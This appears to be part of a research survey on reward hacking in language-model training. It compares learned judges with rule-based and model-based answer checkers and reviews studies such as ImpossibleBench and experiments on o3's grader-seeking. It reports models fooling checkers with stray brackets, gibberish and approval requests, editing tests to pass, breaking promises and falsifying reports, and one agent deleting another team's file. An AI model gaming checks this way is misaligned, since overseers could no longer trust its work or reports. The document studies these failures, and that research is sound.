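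Other methods follow the policy more closely. For example, *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the reward model the policy's internal activity as input and updates a small part of the reward model at every training step.

### Larger judges and judges that reason

Many newer reward models are language models that write their verdicts as text. Some reason about the two answers first, while others give a verdict at once. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared both kinds as judges of creative writing. Its 32-billion-parameter gold model learned from Reddit votes on human-written stories and agreed with those votes on 79% of test pairs. The gold model then labelled further pairs to train judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In the main experiments, policies wrote two stories for each prompt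 and learned from the judge's choice between them. The gold model's verdicts were then used to calculate the policies' Elo scores, which rank competitors by their wins against one another.

The judges had learned only from human-written stories, yet their choices among machine-written ones raised the policies' gold ratings. Larger judges generally helped more, even when they were larger than the policy. When the judges did not reason, the five best checkpoints of a 4-billion-parameter policy had an average rating of 1,467 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, 1,513 with an 8-billion one and 1,630 with a 14-billion one. Among reasoning judges, though, the 8-billion one did slightly better than the 14-billion one. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) also found, in a test on mathematics answers, that larger judges from the same model family were fooled less severely. Both results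 fit the smaller β that larger proxies had in the original experiment.

Reasoning made the judges more accurate but usually worse as rewards. At every size, reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on pairs of human-written stories. But policies trained by judges that did not reason reached a higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings, with an average lead of 126 points across all eight. Policies trained by reasoning judges also lost more of their rating after the peak, an average of 130 points compared with 60 for the others. Even among reasoning judges, accuracy did not reliably predict how good the trained policy would be. A judge saved partway through its training, with 79.2% accuracy, trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%.

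These ratings may be a poor measure of the stories' quality. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best policy trained with a non-reasoning judge began with the same line. The gold model did not reason either, which may have favoured the non-reasoning judges. When Raychev and colleagues had a different language model compare 80 pairs of stories, it chose the stories from policies trained with non-reasoning judges in 42 pairs, close to an even split. The two kinds of judge were also trained by different methods, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of reasoning.

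Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) at first seem to have found the opposite in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their gold model, gpt-oss-120b, reasons before it gives a score. Policies trained by judges that did not reason kept earning higher scores from those judges, but their gold scores eventually fell. Policies trained by reasoning judges achieved very high gold scores. Training with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge led to higher gold scores than training with a 14-billion-parameter judge that did not reason.

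The reasoning judges had learned by copying the gold model's written reasoning, and the researchers found this essential to the result. In the creative-writing study, the gold model gave only verdicts, so the reasoning judges had no reasoning to copy. This difference may explain why the two studies disagree.

However, Liu and colleagues read the answers and found that the successful policies had learned to get high scores from the gold model through deception. The same tricks worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in training. On the creative-writing part of a popular benchmark that GPT-4.1 judges, an 8-billion-parameter policy won about 90% of comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash and ranked above several much stronger models. By the standard of the original overoptimisation experiment, this reward transferred very well, since the gold score stayed high. The judges matched the gold model closely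 enough that a policy that learned to exploit them could also exploit the gold model.

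## Checking mathematical answers by rule or by model

Many mathematics questions, unlike stories, have an answer key, so the reward can depend on whether the model's final answer matches the key rather than on a judge's view of its quality. Researchers call training on such rewards *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The *verifier* that checks the answer can be a program made of hand-written rules, a language model that compares the answer with the key, or a hybrid in which a language model reviews the answers that the rules reject.

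Mathematical answers allow a direct comparison of explicit and learned rewards, since researchers can change only the checker, keeping the same questions, answer key and policy. The comparison is narrow because the model-based checkers below are all given the correct answer, which makes the task easier than judging quality without it.

### Why DeepSeek used rules

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained two language models to reason. The first, R1-Zero, learned from a base model by reinforcement learning alone. Its reward was

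reward = accuracy + format.

For a mathematics question, the model had to put its final answer in a box. A program compared it with the answer key and gave 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For a programming question, the checker ran the model's code on a set of test cases. The format term rewarded the model for marking where its reasoning began and ended.

DeepSeek decided against neural reward models for reasoning tasks because its researchers had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training. Retraining the reward model to prevent this would also have taken computing power and complicated the process. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers, which gives a policy many chances to find one that a reward model would overrate. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

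Rule-based rewards limited what DeepSeek could teach its models. The answers to its 26,000 mathematics questions for reinforcement learning were all numbers, expressions or equations. DeepSeek left out proofs because they are hard to check. The reward also didn't measure readability, and R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. For the second model, R1, DeepSeek added another explicit term to the reward, the share of words in the intended language. This made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance.

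No rule could score general requests such as creative writing, so DeepSeek trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. It used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of reinforcement learning, because longer training on them risked reward hacking. During that stage, R1's score on ArenaHard, a test marked by a language model, rose from 75.6 to 92.3. Some of this gain may have come because the training resembled the test, since DeepSeek had labelled its helpfulness comparisons by prompting a language model in ArenaHard's format.

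### The same questions with a rule and with a judge

A controlled test supports DeepSeek's decision. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained small models on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Either a rule or a language model with 1.5 billion parameters judged whether answers were correct. The language model judge was given the question, the correct answer and the policy's full response, and it returned a score from 1 to 5. The table shows the percentage of test questions each policy answered correctly.

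| Policy | Reward | Before training | No safeguard | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | Rule | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| 0.5 billion parameters | Judge | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | Rule | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | Judge | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

The larger policy almost stopped giving correct answers when it trained on the judge's scores without a safeguard. Ackermann and colleagues saw policies fool the judge with unnecessary brackets and invented formatting tags.

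The gradient penalty is their proposed remedy. If J is the policy's average reward and ∇J is its gradient with respect to the policy's parameters, training maximises

J − γ‖∇J‖²,

where γ here sets the strength of the penalty. This favours policies whose reward changes little when their parameters change slightly. A trick that fools the judge only with exactly the right brackets tends to be a narrow peak in the reward, so the penalty steers training away from it. The researchers warn that it could also favour a broad peak that is wrong. In this test it narrowed the gap between rule and judge to about 8 points for the larger policy and 15 for the smaller one. The judge was no larger than the larger policy, however, and only the smaller policy had repeated runs, so the exact size of the gap means little.

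On MATH, a harder set of questions, a policy trained on rule-based rewards without the penalty kept improving slightly on the easiest group after step 250, but its score on the hardest group fell from 15.2% to 14.3% by step 1,000. Ackermann and colleagues count this as reward hacking, but that stretches the term, because the score could fall without the policy being rewarded for any wrong answer.

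### Correct answers that the rules reject

The simplest rule-based checkers compare the boxed answer with the answer key as text. More capable ones convert both into algebraic expressions and test whether they are equal, using a Python algebra library such as SymPy. These checkers can match 1/2 with 0.5, but they still miss equivalences that depend on the question.

A checker can reject a correct answer because it is written differently from the key. Suppose a question asks for an angle, the key is π/4, and a model answers 45°. A checker given only the two answers may not treat them as angles, and the number 45 does not equal π/4. Another question asks how many points inside an n-sided polygon are crossings of its diagonals. The key uses the symbol for the number of ways to choose four things from n, and a model that writes this out as n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24 can lose its reward.

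Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured how often such rejections happen. They collected 8,000 answers to questions from four mathematics datasets and had GPT-4o label each one right or wrong. Two people checked 1,000 labels, including some from a fifth dataset on general science, and agreed closely with GPT-4o. The table gives the recall of three widely used rule-based checkers on answers from a strong reasoning model with 32 billion parameters.

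| Dataset | VERL (compares text) | Qwen-Math (algebra) | Hugging Face (algebra) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| DeepscaleR | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| ORZ-Math | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| General science | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.47 |

On the mathematics datasets, precision was about 99% or higher for all three checkers, so an answer that passed was almost certainly correct. Recall was lower, especially on Skywork-OR1, the hardest of the four datasets. In general science, the Hugging Face checker recognised only 47% of correct answers, because the same rules did not cover the forms of answer that the new subjects introduced.

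The rules also missed a larger share of correct answers when the answering model was stronger, even when the subject stayed the same. The Hugging Face checker's recall averaged 0.92 on answers from two strong reasoning models and was higher on answers from weaker ones. Huang and colleagues explain that only strong models solve the complex questions, and the rules misjudge answers to those questions. This differs from the failure in the traffic and pandemic simulators, where stronger learners found behaviour that the hand-written rewards wrongly favoured.

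### Why the two kinds of error differ

A checker can reject a correct answer or accept a wrong one. To see what each does to training, consider GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used. The model answers each question 16 times, and training makes an answer more or less likely according to its *advantage*,

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose four of the 16 answers are correct and the checker accepts all four. Each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If the checker rejects one of the correct answers because of its form, the three it accepts get 2.08 and the rejected one gets −0.48, the same as the wrong answers. The model still learns to solve the problem, and also to write the answer in the form the checker recognises. If the model always writes 45° and the checker accepts only π/4, all 16 rewards are 0 and the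 model learns nothing from the question. Wrongful rejections therefore mostly slow learning, and the model can often reduce them by changing how it writes its answers.

When the checker wrongly accepts an answer, training tends to produce more answers like it. Suppose a question is too hard for the model, and 15 of its 16 attempts get no reward, but the other is a stray bracket that the checker accepts. The bracket's advantage is 3.87, more than twice that of the correct answers in the first example. Training then makes the bracket more likely, and the reward keeps rising although the model has learned no mathematics. As with the learned rewards in the robot tasks, a low error rate on ordinary answers does little to prevent this.

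### Adding a model to the rules

Huang and colleagues tried to recover the lost answers with a hybrid checker, which consults a language model only when the rules reject an answer. If the rules recognise a share ρ of correct answers, and the model recognises a share m of the correct answers that the rules miss, the hybrid's recall is

ρ + (1 − ρ)m.

On DeepscaleR, the Hugging Face rules had a recall of 93.5%. An untuned reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters accepted about half of the correct answers that the rules missed, which raised recall to 96.8%. It also accepted some wrong answers, so precision fell from 99.5% to 98.6%.

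The researchers also fine-tuned this model for checking, using about 20,000 of its own verdicts that agreed with GPT-4o. They gave it the question as well as the two answers. On answers that the rules had rejected, tuning raised its average recall from 0.49 to 0.62 and its precision from 0.68 to 0.73. The researchers also tested *general-verifier*, another group's tuned checker of the same size.

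They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, with each checker. The first two columns of results below are averages over six mathematics benchmarks, and the last is accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Dashes mark unreported results.

| Checker | Trained on DeepscaleR | Trained on Skywork-OR1 | Trained on general science |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
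| Rules | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Rules and untuned model | 57.3 | – | – |
| Rules and general-verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |
| Rules and the researchers' tuned model | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |

Recovering correct answers that the rules had rejected improved results. The untuned model added 2.3 points on DeepscaleR and increased training time by about a quarter. Further training with rules alone did not make up the difference. The gain from general-verifier was largest in general science, where the rules had rejected the most correct answers.

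The tuned model did well on the labelled answers but worked poorly as a reward. On Skywork-OR1, it produced a worse policy than rules alone did, and in general science it produced a policy slightly worse than the model before training. Its score of 55.6 on DeepscaleR looks acceptable only because the table lists the best checkpoint from each run, and this run later collapsed.

### An open bracket that passes as an answer

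To find out what had gone wrong, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o mark the policy's answers to 1,000 sampled training questions at every checkpoint. For most checkers, the training reward stayed close to GPT-4o's marks. With the tuned model as the checker, the training reward jumped after about 450 iterations on DeepscaleR, while GPT-4o's marks later fell steeply. The reward and the marks also diverged at about step 400 on Skywork-OR1 and step 200 in general science.

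The policy had learned to answer with a single character, such as an opening curly bracket, or with a long string of gibberish. In one case the correct answer was 0.3 and the policy wrote only the bracket. In its reasoning, the checker treated the bracket as the start of a set, filled in 0.3 from the key, and concluded that {0.3} was equivalent to 0.3. The mistake depended on the checker seeing the correct answer, which should make checking easier.

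Huang and colleagues then tried 13 kinds of trick answer on a range of checkers, using 471 questions. The tricks included stray symbols, gibberish, a claim that the answer was correct, and instructions to approve it. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers that passed.

| Checker | Parameters | Stray symbols | Average of all 13 tricks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model from the hybrid | 1.5 billion | 23.6 | 12.3 |
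| The same model after tuning | 1.5 billion | 29.5 | 18.8 |
| general-verifier | 1.5 billion | 5.9 | 7.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 72 billion | 18.9 | 12.0 |
| Qwen2.5 | 72 billion | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| xVerify | 0.5 billion | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| xVerify | 3 billion | 0.2 | 0.4 |

If a stray symbol passes 30% of the time, the model gets more reward on average by outputting that symbol than by honestly attempting any question it solves less than 30% of the time.

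The untuned model's good result in training is less reassuring because stray symbols fooled it almost as often as they fooled the tuned one. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to find the flaw. If so, the same checker could fail with a stronger policy. The 72-billion-parameter mathematics model accepted about as many trick answers as the untuned 1.5-billion-parameter one, so size alone did not solve the problem.

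### A checker that only gives a verdict

The two xVerify models stand out in the table. They are *discriminative* checkers, which output a verdict without writing any reasoning first, while the others are *generative*. Huang and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that a trick answer can mislead a checker by steering its written reasoning, as the bracket did, and discriminative checkers don't write any. The other is that training a model only to separate correct answers from incorrect ones may also teach it to ignore irrelevant details.

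They tested the larger xVerify model in a hybrid with rules on DeepscaleR. At the seven checkpoints they report, up to step 550, the training reward and GPT-4o's marks differed by less than 0.004. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose to 21.7%, compared with 15.3% for rules alone and 20.4% for rules with the untuned model. The smaller xVerify model resisted the tricks just as well, so size does not explain the result. But both models come from the same developer and training recipe, which may matter as much as their lack of reasoning. The run also ended only about 100 steps after the point where the policy had begun to exploit the tuned model.

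The result also fits the creative-writing study by Raychev and colleagues, where judges that did not reason usually trained better policies.

### When the answers are matrices and functions

Most of these datasets have short answers. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Principia Collection, a training set of 248,748 graduate-level problems whose answers are equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices or piecewise functions. Such answers can take many equivalent forms. In the paper's examples, Sympy failed to match −4ni with −4in when the imaginary unit i was typeset differently in each. It also rejected a correct infinite product because the running variable was m instead of n and the answer key contained a few extra words.

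To find out which checkers they could trust on such answers, Aggarwal and colleagues drew 200 answers to problems from PrincipiaBench, their test set. Math-Verify (the Hugging Face checker) had accepted 100 that OpenAI's o3 rejected, and o3 had accepted the other 100, which Math-Verify rejected. Two people judged each answer, and the researchers kept the 168 cases where both gave the same verdict. Of these, o3 was right in 158 and Math-Verify in 10.

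The sample includes only answers on which the two checkers disagreed, so 94% is not Math-Verify's overall error rate. If they disagreed on 500 of 10,000 answers, for example, and Math-Verify was wrong on 94% of those, it would have made 470 errors, or 4.7% of all answers, plus any errors that both checkers made. Math-Verify wrongly accepted 88 answers and wrongly rejected 70, but the researchers had fixed the number of each kind of disagreement in advance, so these counts cannot show which kind of error is more common. The 88 wrong acceptances do show that a rule-based checker can accept wrong answers when the expressions are complicated, despite its high precision on simpler ones.

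The researchers next trained a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with three checkers. They used DeepscaleR, where most answers are numbers, and then the Principia Collection. Before training, the model averaged 13.31 across PrincipiaBench and four sets of numerical and multiple-choice questions.

| Checker | Agreement with people on the 168 cases | Score after DeepscaleR | Score after Principia |
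|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify (rules) | 6.0% | 28.67 | 16.30 |
| general-verifier (1.5 billion parameters, tuned) | 82.7% | 29.93 | 9.54 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (120 billion parameters, untuned) | 95.2% | 30.45 | 31.80 |

The choice of checker made a difference of less than 2 points with numerical answers and 22 points with complex answers. Rules gave a small gain overall, but accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell from 12.5% to 5.5%.

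general-verifier left the model worse than before training, with only 0.4% on the AIME. In the experiments of Huang and colleagues, the same checker had worked well on Skywork-OR1 and general science, so a learned checker can transfer to some new kinds of answer and fail on others. There, however, it had worked behind a rule-based filter, on different questions and with a different policy. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that even a slightly imperfect checker can do serious damage. A policy that learned to exploit general-verifier would explain the drop, especially as trick answers had fooled it before.

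GPT-OSS-120B had an advantage in this comparison because it had also written the problems and the answer key. It answered each problem eight times, and the researchers kept the problem if it judged at least five of the answers equivalent. A mistake it makes consistently could therefore appear in both the key and its verdicts. But training with it also raised accuracy on the AIME, which has its own key, from 12.5% to 22.7%, so much of the improvement must be real.

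Developers could instead avoid the problem by asking questions with simple answers, such as numbers, which rules can check well. Aggarwal and colleagues wrote new problems on the same subjects with numerical answers, and training on them gave an average score of 31.19, almost as high as the 31.80 from complex answers. The score on PrincipiaBench itself, however, was about 2 points lower. Multiple-choice problems gave an average of only 25.15, probably because a model can work backwards from the options.

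The researchers also used language models as judges, both with and without an answer key. A judge trained on the policy's own answers led to better policies than one trained on other models' answers, which fits the earlier finding that a reward model needs to keep up with the policy. The judge also had to be clearly stronger than the policy, which is a practical limit because developers of the most capable models may have no stronger judge.

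### Writing rules from preferences

DeepSeek had to use learned rewards for writing and conversation because it had no answer key or rule for them. In *AUTORULE*, Wang and Xiong (2025) had a language model derive rules from preference data. They gave DeepSeek-R1 a set of 256 answer pairs with the preferred answer marked, asked it to explain each preference, and had it extract general rules from its own reasoning. Merging duplicate rules typically cut the list to 1% or 2% of its original length. One of the remaining rules is that the model should ask for clarification when a request is ambiguous.

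During training, a smaller language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, decided whether each answer followed each rule. Ignoring a KL penalty, the reward was

r̂(x, y) + 10 × (share of rules followed) − 7.5,

where r̂ is an ordinary learned reward model. The rules are explicit and anyone can read them, but a language model applies them and a learned reward still supplies part of the score. When Wang and Xiong had the judge repeat its verdicts 100 times with random sampling, about 84% of the verdicts on a given rule and answer agreed with the majority. The same written rule can therefore give the same answer different rewards.

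The rules helped more on unfamiliar prompts than on familiar ones. On test prompts from the dataset that supplied the rules, the policy trained with rules beat its starting version 77.2% of the time, compared with 76.1% for the best policy trained without them. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses other prompts and compares answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, the policy trained with rules won 21.6% of comparisons after adjusting for length, compared with 16.8% for the best policy trained without them.

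Wang and Xiong also trained for a second pass through the data to look for reward hacking. Two of the three policies without rules started to decline on the familiar prompts, while the policy with rules did not. On AlpacaEval, the policy with rules finished about 5 points ahead of the others. Wang and Xiong used only 128 prompts for each of these measurements, which gives a standard error of roughly 3.5 points at a win rate near 20%.

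The gain also depended on details outside the rules. Wang and Xiong instructed the judge to count a rule as satisfied only if the answer was also concise. Two versions without this instruction, the scaling by 10, or both had win rates of 14.5% and 16.5% on AlpacaEval, no better than the best policy without rules. Much of the gain may therefore come from the hand-written demand for brevity and the weight given to the rules.

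## Program checks with gaps: policy rules and code tests

The mathematics checkers failed when they incorrectly determined whether an answer matched the key. A check can also fail by measuring too little, even if it is right about everything it measures. For example, a test that runs a program on five inputs shows whether the program passes on those five, but not whether it would pass on others. Program checks are narrow because they usually reward the final result and ignore how the model reached it, yet people often assume they resist reward hacking because they are objective (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*).

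### An exact score for explanations

To measure what a gap costs, researchers need a complete check to compare with the incomplete one. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, found a task that has one. Their model explains the decisions of an access policy, a program that allows or blocks requests such as sending an email. ("Rulebook" is a clearer name for this program, since the trained model is also a policy.)

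Each request has ten features, including the user's role, the login level and the destination. Their values combine in 124,416 ways, few enough for a computer to try them all. A set of features is a *sufficient reason* for a decision if fixing their values guarantees that decision, whatever values the other features take. The reason is minimal if leaving out any one feature would remove that guarantee.

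The model writes a few sentences explaining a decision, and a program picks out the features it cites. Precision is the share of cited features that belong to some minimal sufficient reason. Recall is the share of a minimal sufficient reason that the explanation covers, using whichever reason fits best. The exact reward is

F₁ = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

minus penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision. One explanation in the experiment cited eight features when only three mattered. Its precision was 3/8 and its recall was 1, so it scored 0.55.

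Arunkumar and colleagues then weakened this reward in seven ways and trained a 4-billion-parameter model on each version for 150 steps. They also scored every answer with the exact reward, but did not use those scores in training. The final scores come from 96 requests under four rulebooks that the model had not seen in training. Before training, the model scored 0.731. Where the table lists two scores, they come from separate runs.

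| Reward used in training | What is wrong with it | Chance of scoring the worse of two explanations higher | Final exact score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Nothing | 0% | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Decision only | Ignores the reasons | 45% | 0.714 |
| Sufficiency | Ignores irrelevant extra features | 21% | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | Ignores irrelevant extra features | 19% | 0.692 |
| Random misreading, 5% per feature | Sometimes misreads what the explanation cites | 8% | 0.821 |
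| Random misreading, 15% | As above | 19% | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Random misreading, 30% | As above | 35% | 0.641 |
| Coarse features | Cannot tell similar features apart | 4% | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated rulebook | Lacks one rule | 7% | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model reader | May misread what the explanation cites | 9% | 0.865 |

The model exploited two of the checks, sufficiency and recall only, by citing more features. A model that cites almost every feature will almost certainly include the relevant ones, and neither check penalizes irrelevant ones. In one sufficiency run, the average number of features cited rose from 5.1 to 8.6. In the other, the check gave the final model 0.940 when its exact score was 0.667.

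The decision-only check failed differently. The model nearly always stated the right decision, so all its answers to a request usually earned the same reward. That left the model with nothing to learn from in 137 of the 150 steps.

The outdated rulebook is the closest of the seven to an environment shift, since it resembles a check that an engineer wrote before the company added a rule. It scored explanations much too low but mostly ranked them correctly, so training on it worked about as well as training on the exact reward. In the language model version, Claude Haiku identified the cited features and the formula stayed the same. This partly learned reward did no measurable harm in its single run. The sufficiency and recall-only formulas did harm, even though they parsed every explanation exactly as the true reward did.

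Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that overly generous checks do more damage than overly harsh ones. The raw scores from these runs don't show this, because 15% random misreading lowered them about as much as the sufficiency check did. The difference appears only after they adjust for the share of steps in which the model could learn anything.

### What carried over to other models and rulebooks

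A second implementation supports their conclusion better. The researchers repeated the training in different software, with two base models and several technical variations. The sufficiency check again scored worse than the exact reward in all ten reported comparisons, by more than two standard errors in seven of them. Recall only lost 0.122, while random misreading lost at most 0.071.

The sufficiency check caused an average loss of 0.218 in the first implementation, but only 0.017 to 0.096 in the second. The researchers tested several explanations and ruled out most of them. One poorly prepared model lost only 0.017, but the same model lost 0.087 after more initial training, so a model may need some skill at the task before it can exploit the check.

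Arunkumar and colleagues also tested the trained models on 80 requests under five real, public rulebooks with unfamiliar features. The model trained on the sufficiency check still cited nearly everything, with a recall of 0.965. The researchers call this exported damage, but by the study's own measure the habit did no harm on the new rulebooks. The model's average F₁ was 0.779, the highest of any model in the test, compared with 0.740 and 0.745 for the models trained on the exact reward, though these differences were too small to rank the models reliably. Its precision was the same as before the flawed training.

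These results all come from one kind of task, explaining rulebook decisions, and from models of about 4 billion parameters. An 8-billion-parameter model did not fit on the available hardware. The researchers learned little from training on real rulebooks, because the explanations were so easy that even the exact reward gave no signal in 85 of 150 steps.

### When only the last two digits count

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studied a simpler gap. A model with half a billion parameters had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, but the check covered only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint that began with wrong digits and ended in the right two, so copying the hint earned full reward.

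The check was accurate on the digits it tested. But after 20 rounds of training, it accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to new prompts, and only 2.2% were correct.

The check gives correct answers and accepted errors the same reward, so one might expect training to leave the balance between them alone. Moya and colleagues show why it can shift. Take a single prompt with one correct answer, one wrong answer that the check accepts and one that it rejects, with probabilities G, H and N. In a simple model of training, the odds of the accepted error against the correct answer change at the rate

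d/dt log(H/G) = N(H − G).

If H is 0.3, G is 0.2 and N is 0.5, the rate is 0.05, so the accepted error gains on the correct answer. The error's lead then grows, because training reinforces whatever the model already does more often. What a language model learns on one prompt also affects its answers to others, so a shortcut that works on every prompt, such as copying the hint, probably doesn't need to start out more common than the correct answer.

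In a separate simulation, Moya and colleagues varied the initial share of accepted answers that were wrong. At 10%, correctness improved throughout training. At 30%, it improved and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning. The reward rose in all three cases, even when correctness fell.

### When auditing helps

More careful record-keeping would not have helped the engineer detect the problem. Suppose two versions of the task use the same check, but every accepted answer is correct in the first and some are wrong in the second. The check returns the same rewards in both, so the model makes the same updates and the training records are identical. Moya and colleagues prove that no monitor using only these records can tell the two versions apart, so it needs outside information about what counts as correct.

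An *audit* establishes whether an accepted answer is really correct. The method uses audits to make wrong answers less likely, and removes any part of this correction that would change how fast acceptance is rising. It assumes that the check never rejects a correct answer, so the probability of acceptance is the probability of a correct answer plus the probability of an accepted error. Any probability the correction takes from accepted errors therefore goes to correct answers. In the simulation, an audit correction without this adjustment at first made both correct answers and accepted errors less likely.

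The digit model got 97.2% of new prompts right when every accepted answer was audited, and 95.2% when a random quarter were. Partial auditing works when the audited errors resemble the others, because training that suppresses them also suppresses the rest. It works less well if the audits miss a type of error, the labels are wrong or the model's behaviour changes after the audits. Very sparse audits also make training noisy, because each audited error has to represent many unaudited ones. In this experiment a program could label every answer. For most real tasks, someone would first have to find a better check, and the time or money needed to use it would determine how many answers they could audit.

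### Code tests that contradict the task

Code tests are a real example of incomplete checks, because they cover only some of what a program should do. Arunkumar and colleagues cite an audit by Rajan (2026), which found that an incorrect repair can pass the tests for 28.5% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software repair tasks.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often models satisfy the tests instead of the task. They altered tests in two sets of programming problems to contradict the written instructions, so that a model could pass only by cheating. In the "one-off" version, a single expected result was wrong. In the "conflicting" version, two tests required different results from the same code. The models were told to follow the instructions, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was faulty.

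Models attempted 349 altered repair tasks from SWE-bench and 103 shorter problems from LiveCodeBench. OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off repair tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off short problems. Some models mostly edited the tests, while others also wrote code that passed the tests without following the instructions. More capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one.

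Cheating rates depended heavily on the instructions. On the conflicting short problems, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time when told to pass all the tests and 1% when told to stop at a faulty test. Stricter instructions reduced cheating by OpenAI's o3 from over 85% to 33%. On the conflicting repair tasks, Zhong and colleagues also let models end the task by asking for human help, which cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

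A later forum post, *aleval do language models lie about reward hacking*, tested newer models on the short problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 92.2% of them, GPT-5.4 passed 80.6%, and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 3.9%. When asked, Gemini and GPT-5.4 always admitted what they had done. The post suggests that they misunderstood the task rather than trying to deceive anyone. If so, some of the measured cheating came from models reasonably guessing that the tests define what the user wants.

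ImpossibleBench tests finished models and does not train them on faulty tests, so it cannot show where the behaviour came from.

### From one flawed check to a wider habit

A model that exploits a flawed check might learn only that trick, or it might start seeking reward in general. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the source of the o3 experiments mentioned earlier, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts to change what it believed its grader wanted. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and the developers another, while the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Later versions of o3 sided more with their grader.

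Another experiment used the same method to study honesty. A coding agent had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but it could finish its task only by using that tool. One copy of the agent learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
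|---|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap also grew in a second test, where the agent could falsify a report. The experiment doesn't show that flaws in o3's rewards caused the change, since a model can learn to think about its grader even if the grader has no flaws.

Redwood Research, a safety organisation, trained two other models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, on coding tasks with tests they could alter, and both learned to alter them. Højmark and colleagues compared the trained models with the originals on a harmless choice between two ways of writing a list. After training, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned altering tests, so the models had learned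 something broader than how to alter them. But the comparison lacks a model trained in the same way on tests it could not alter, so some of the increase may come from reinforcement learning itself.

Højmark and colleagues cite *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, November 2025) as evidence of a more serious problem, that training on open reward hacking increases misaligned behaviour on prompts unlike those in training. They suggest that such models come to treat the grader's approval as a separate goal from doing the task. Instructions that bring what developers say they want closer to what they reward can partly prevent the misaligned behaviour from spreading to other prompts.

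This kind of transfer differs from that in the robot and language cases. The flawed reward is used only in the old environment, but the model's habit of pleasing graders carries over to the new one.

### What current cheating rates leave open

Recent models differ widely in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

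These rates do not show which kind of reward caused the behaviour, because developers train such models on a mixture of program checks, learned reward models and demonstrations, and the tracker tests only the finished models. Its definition of cheating also includes behaviour other than fooling a test. In one example, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a file that another team was using.

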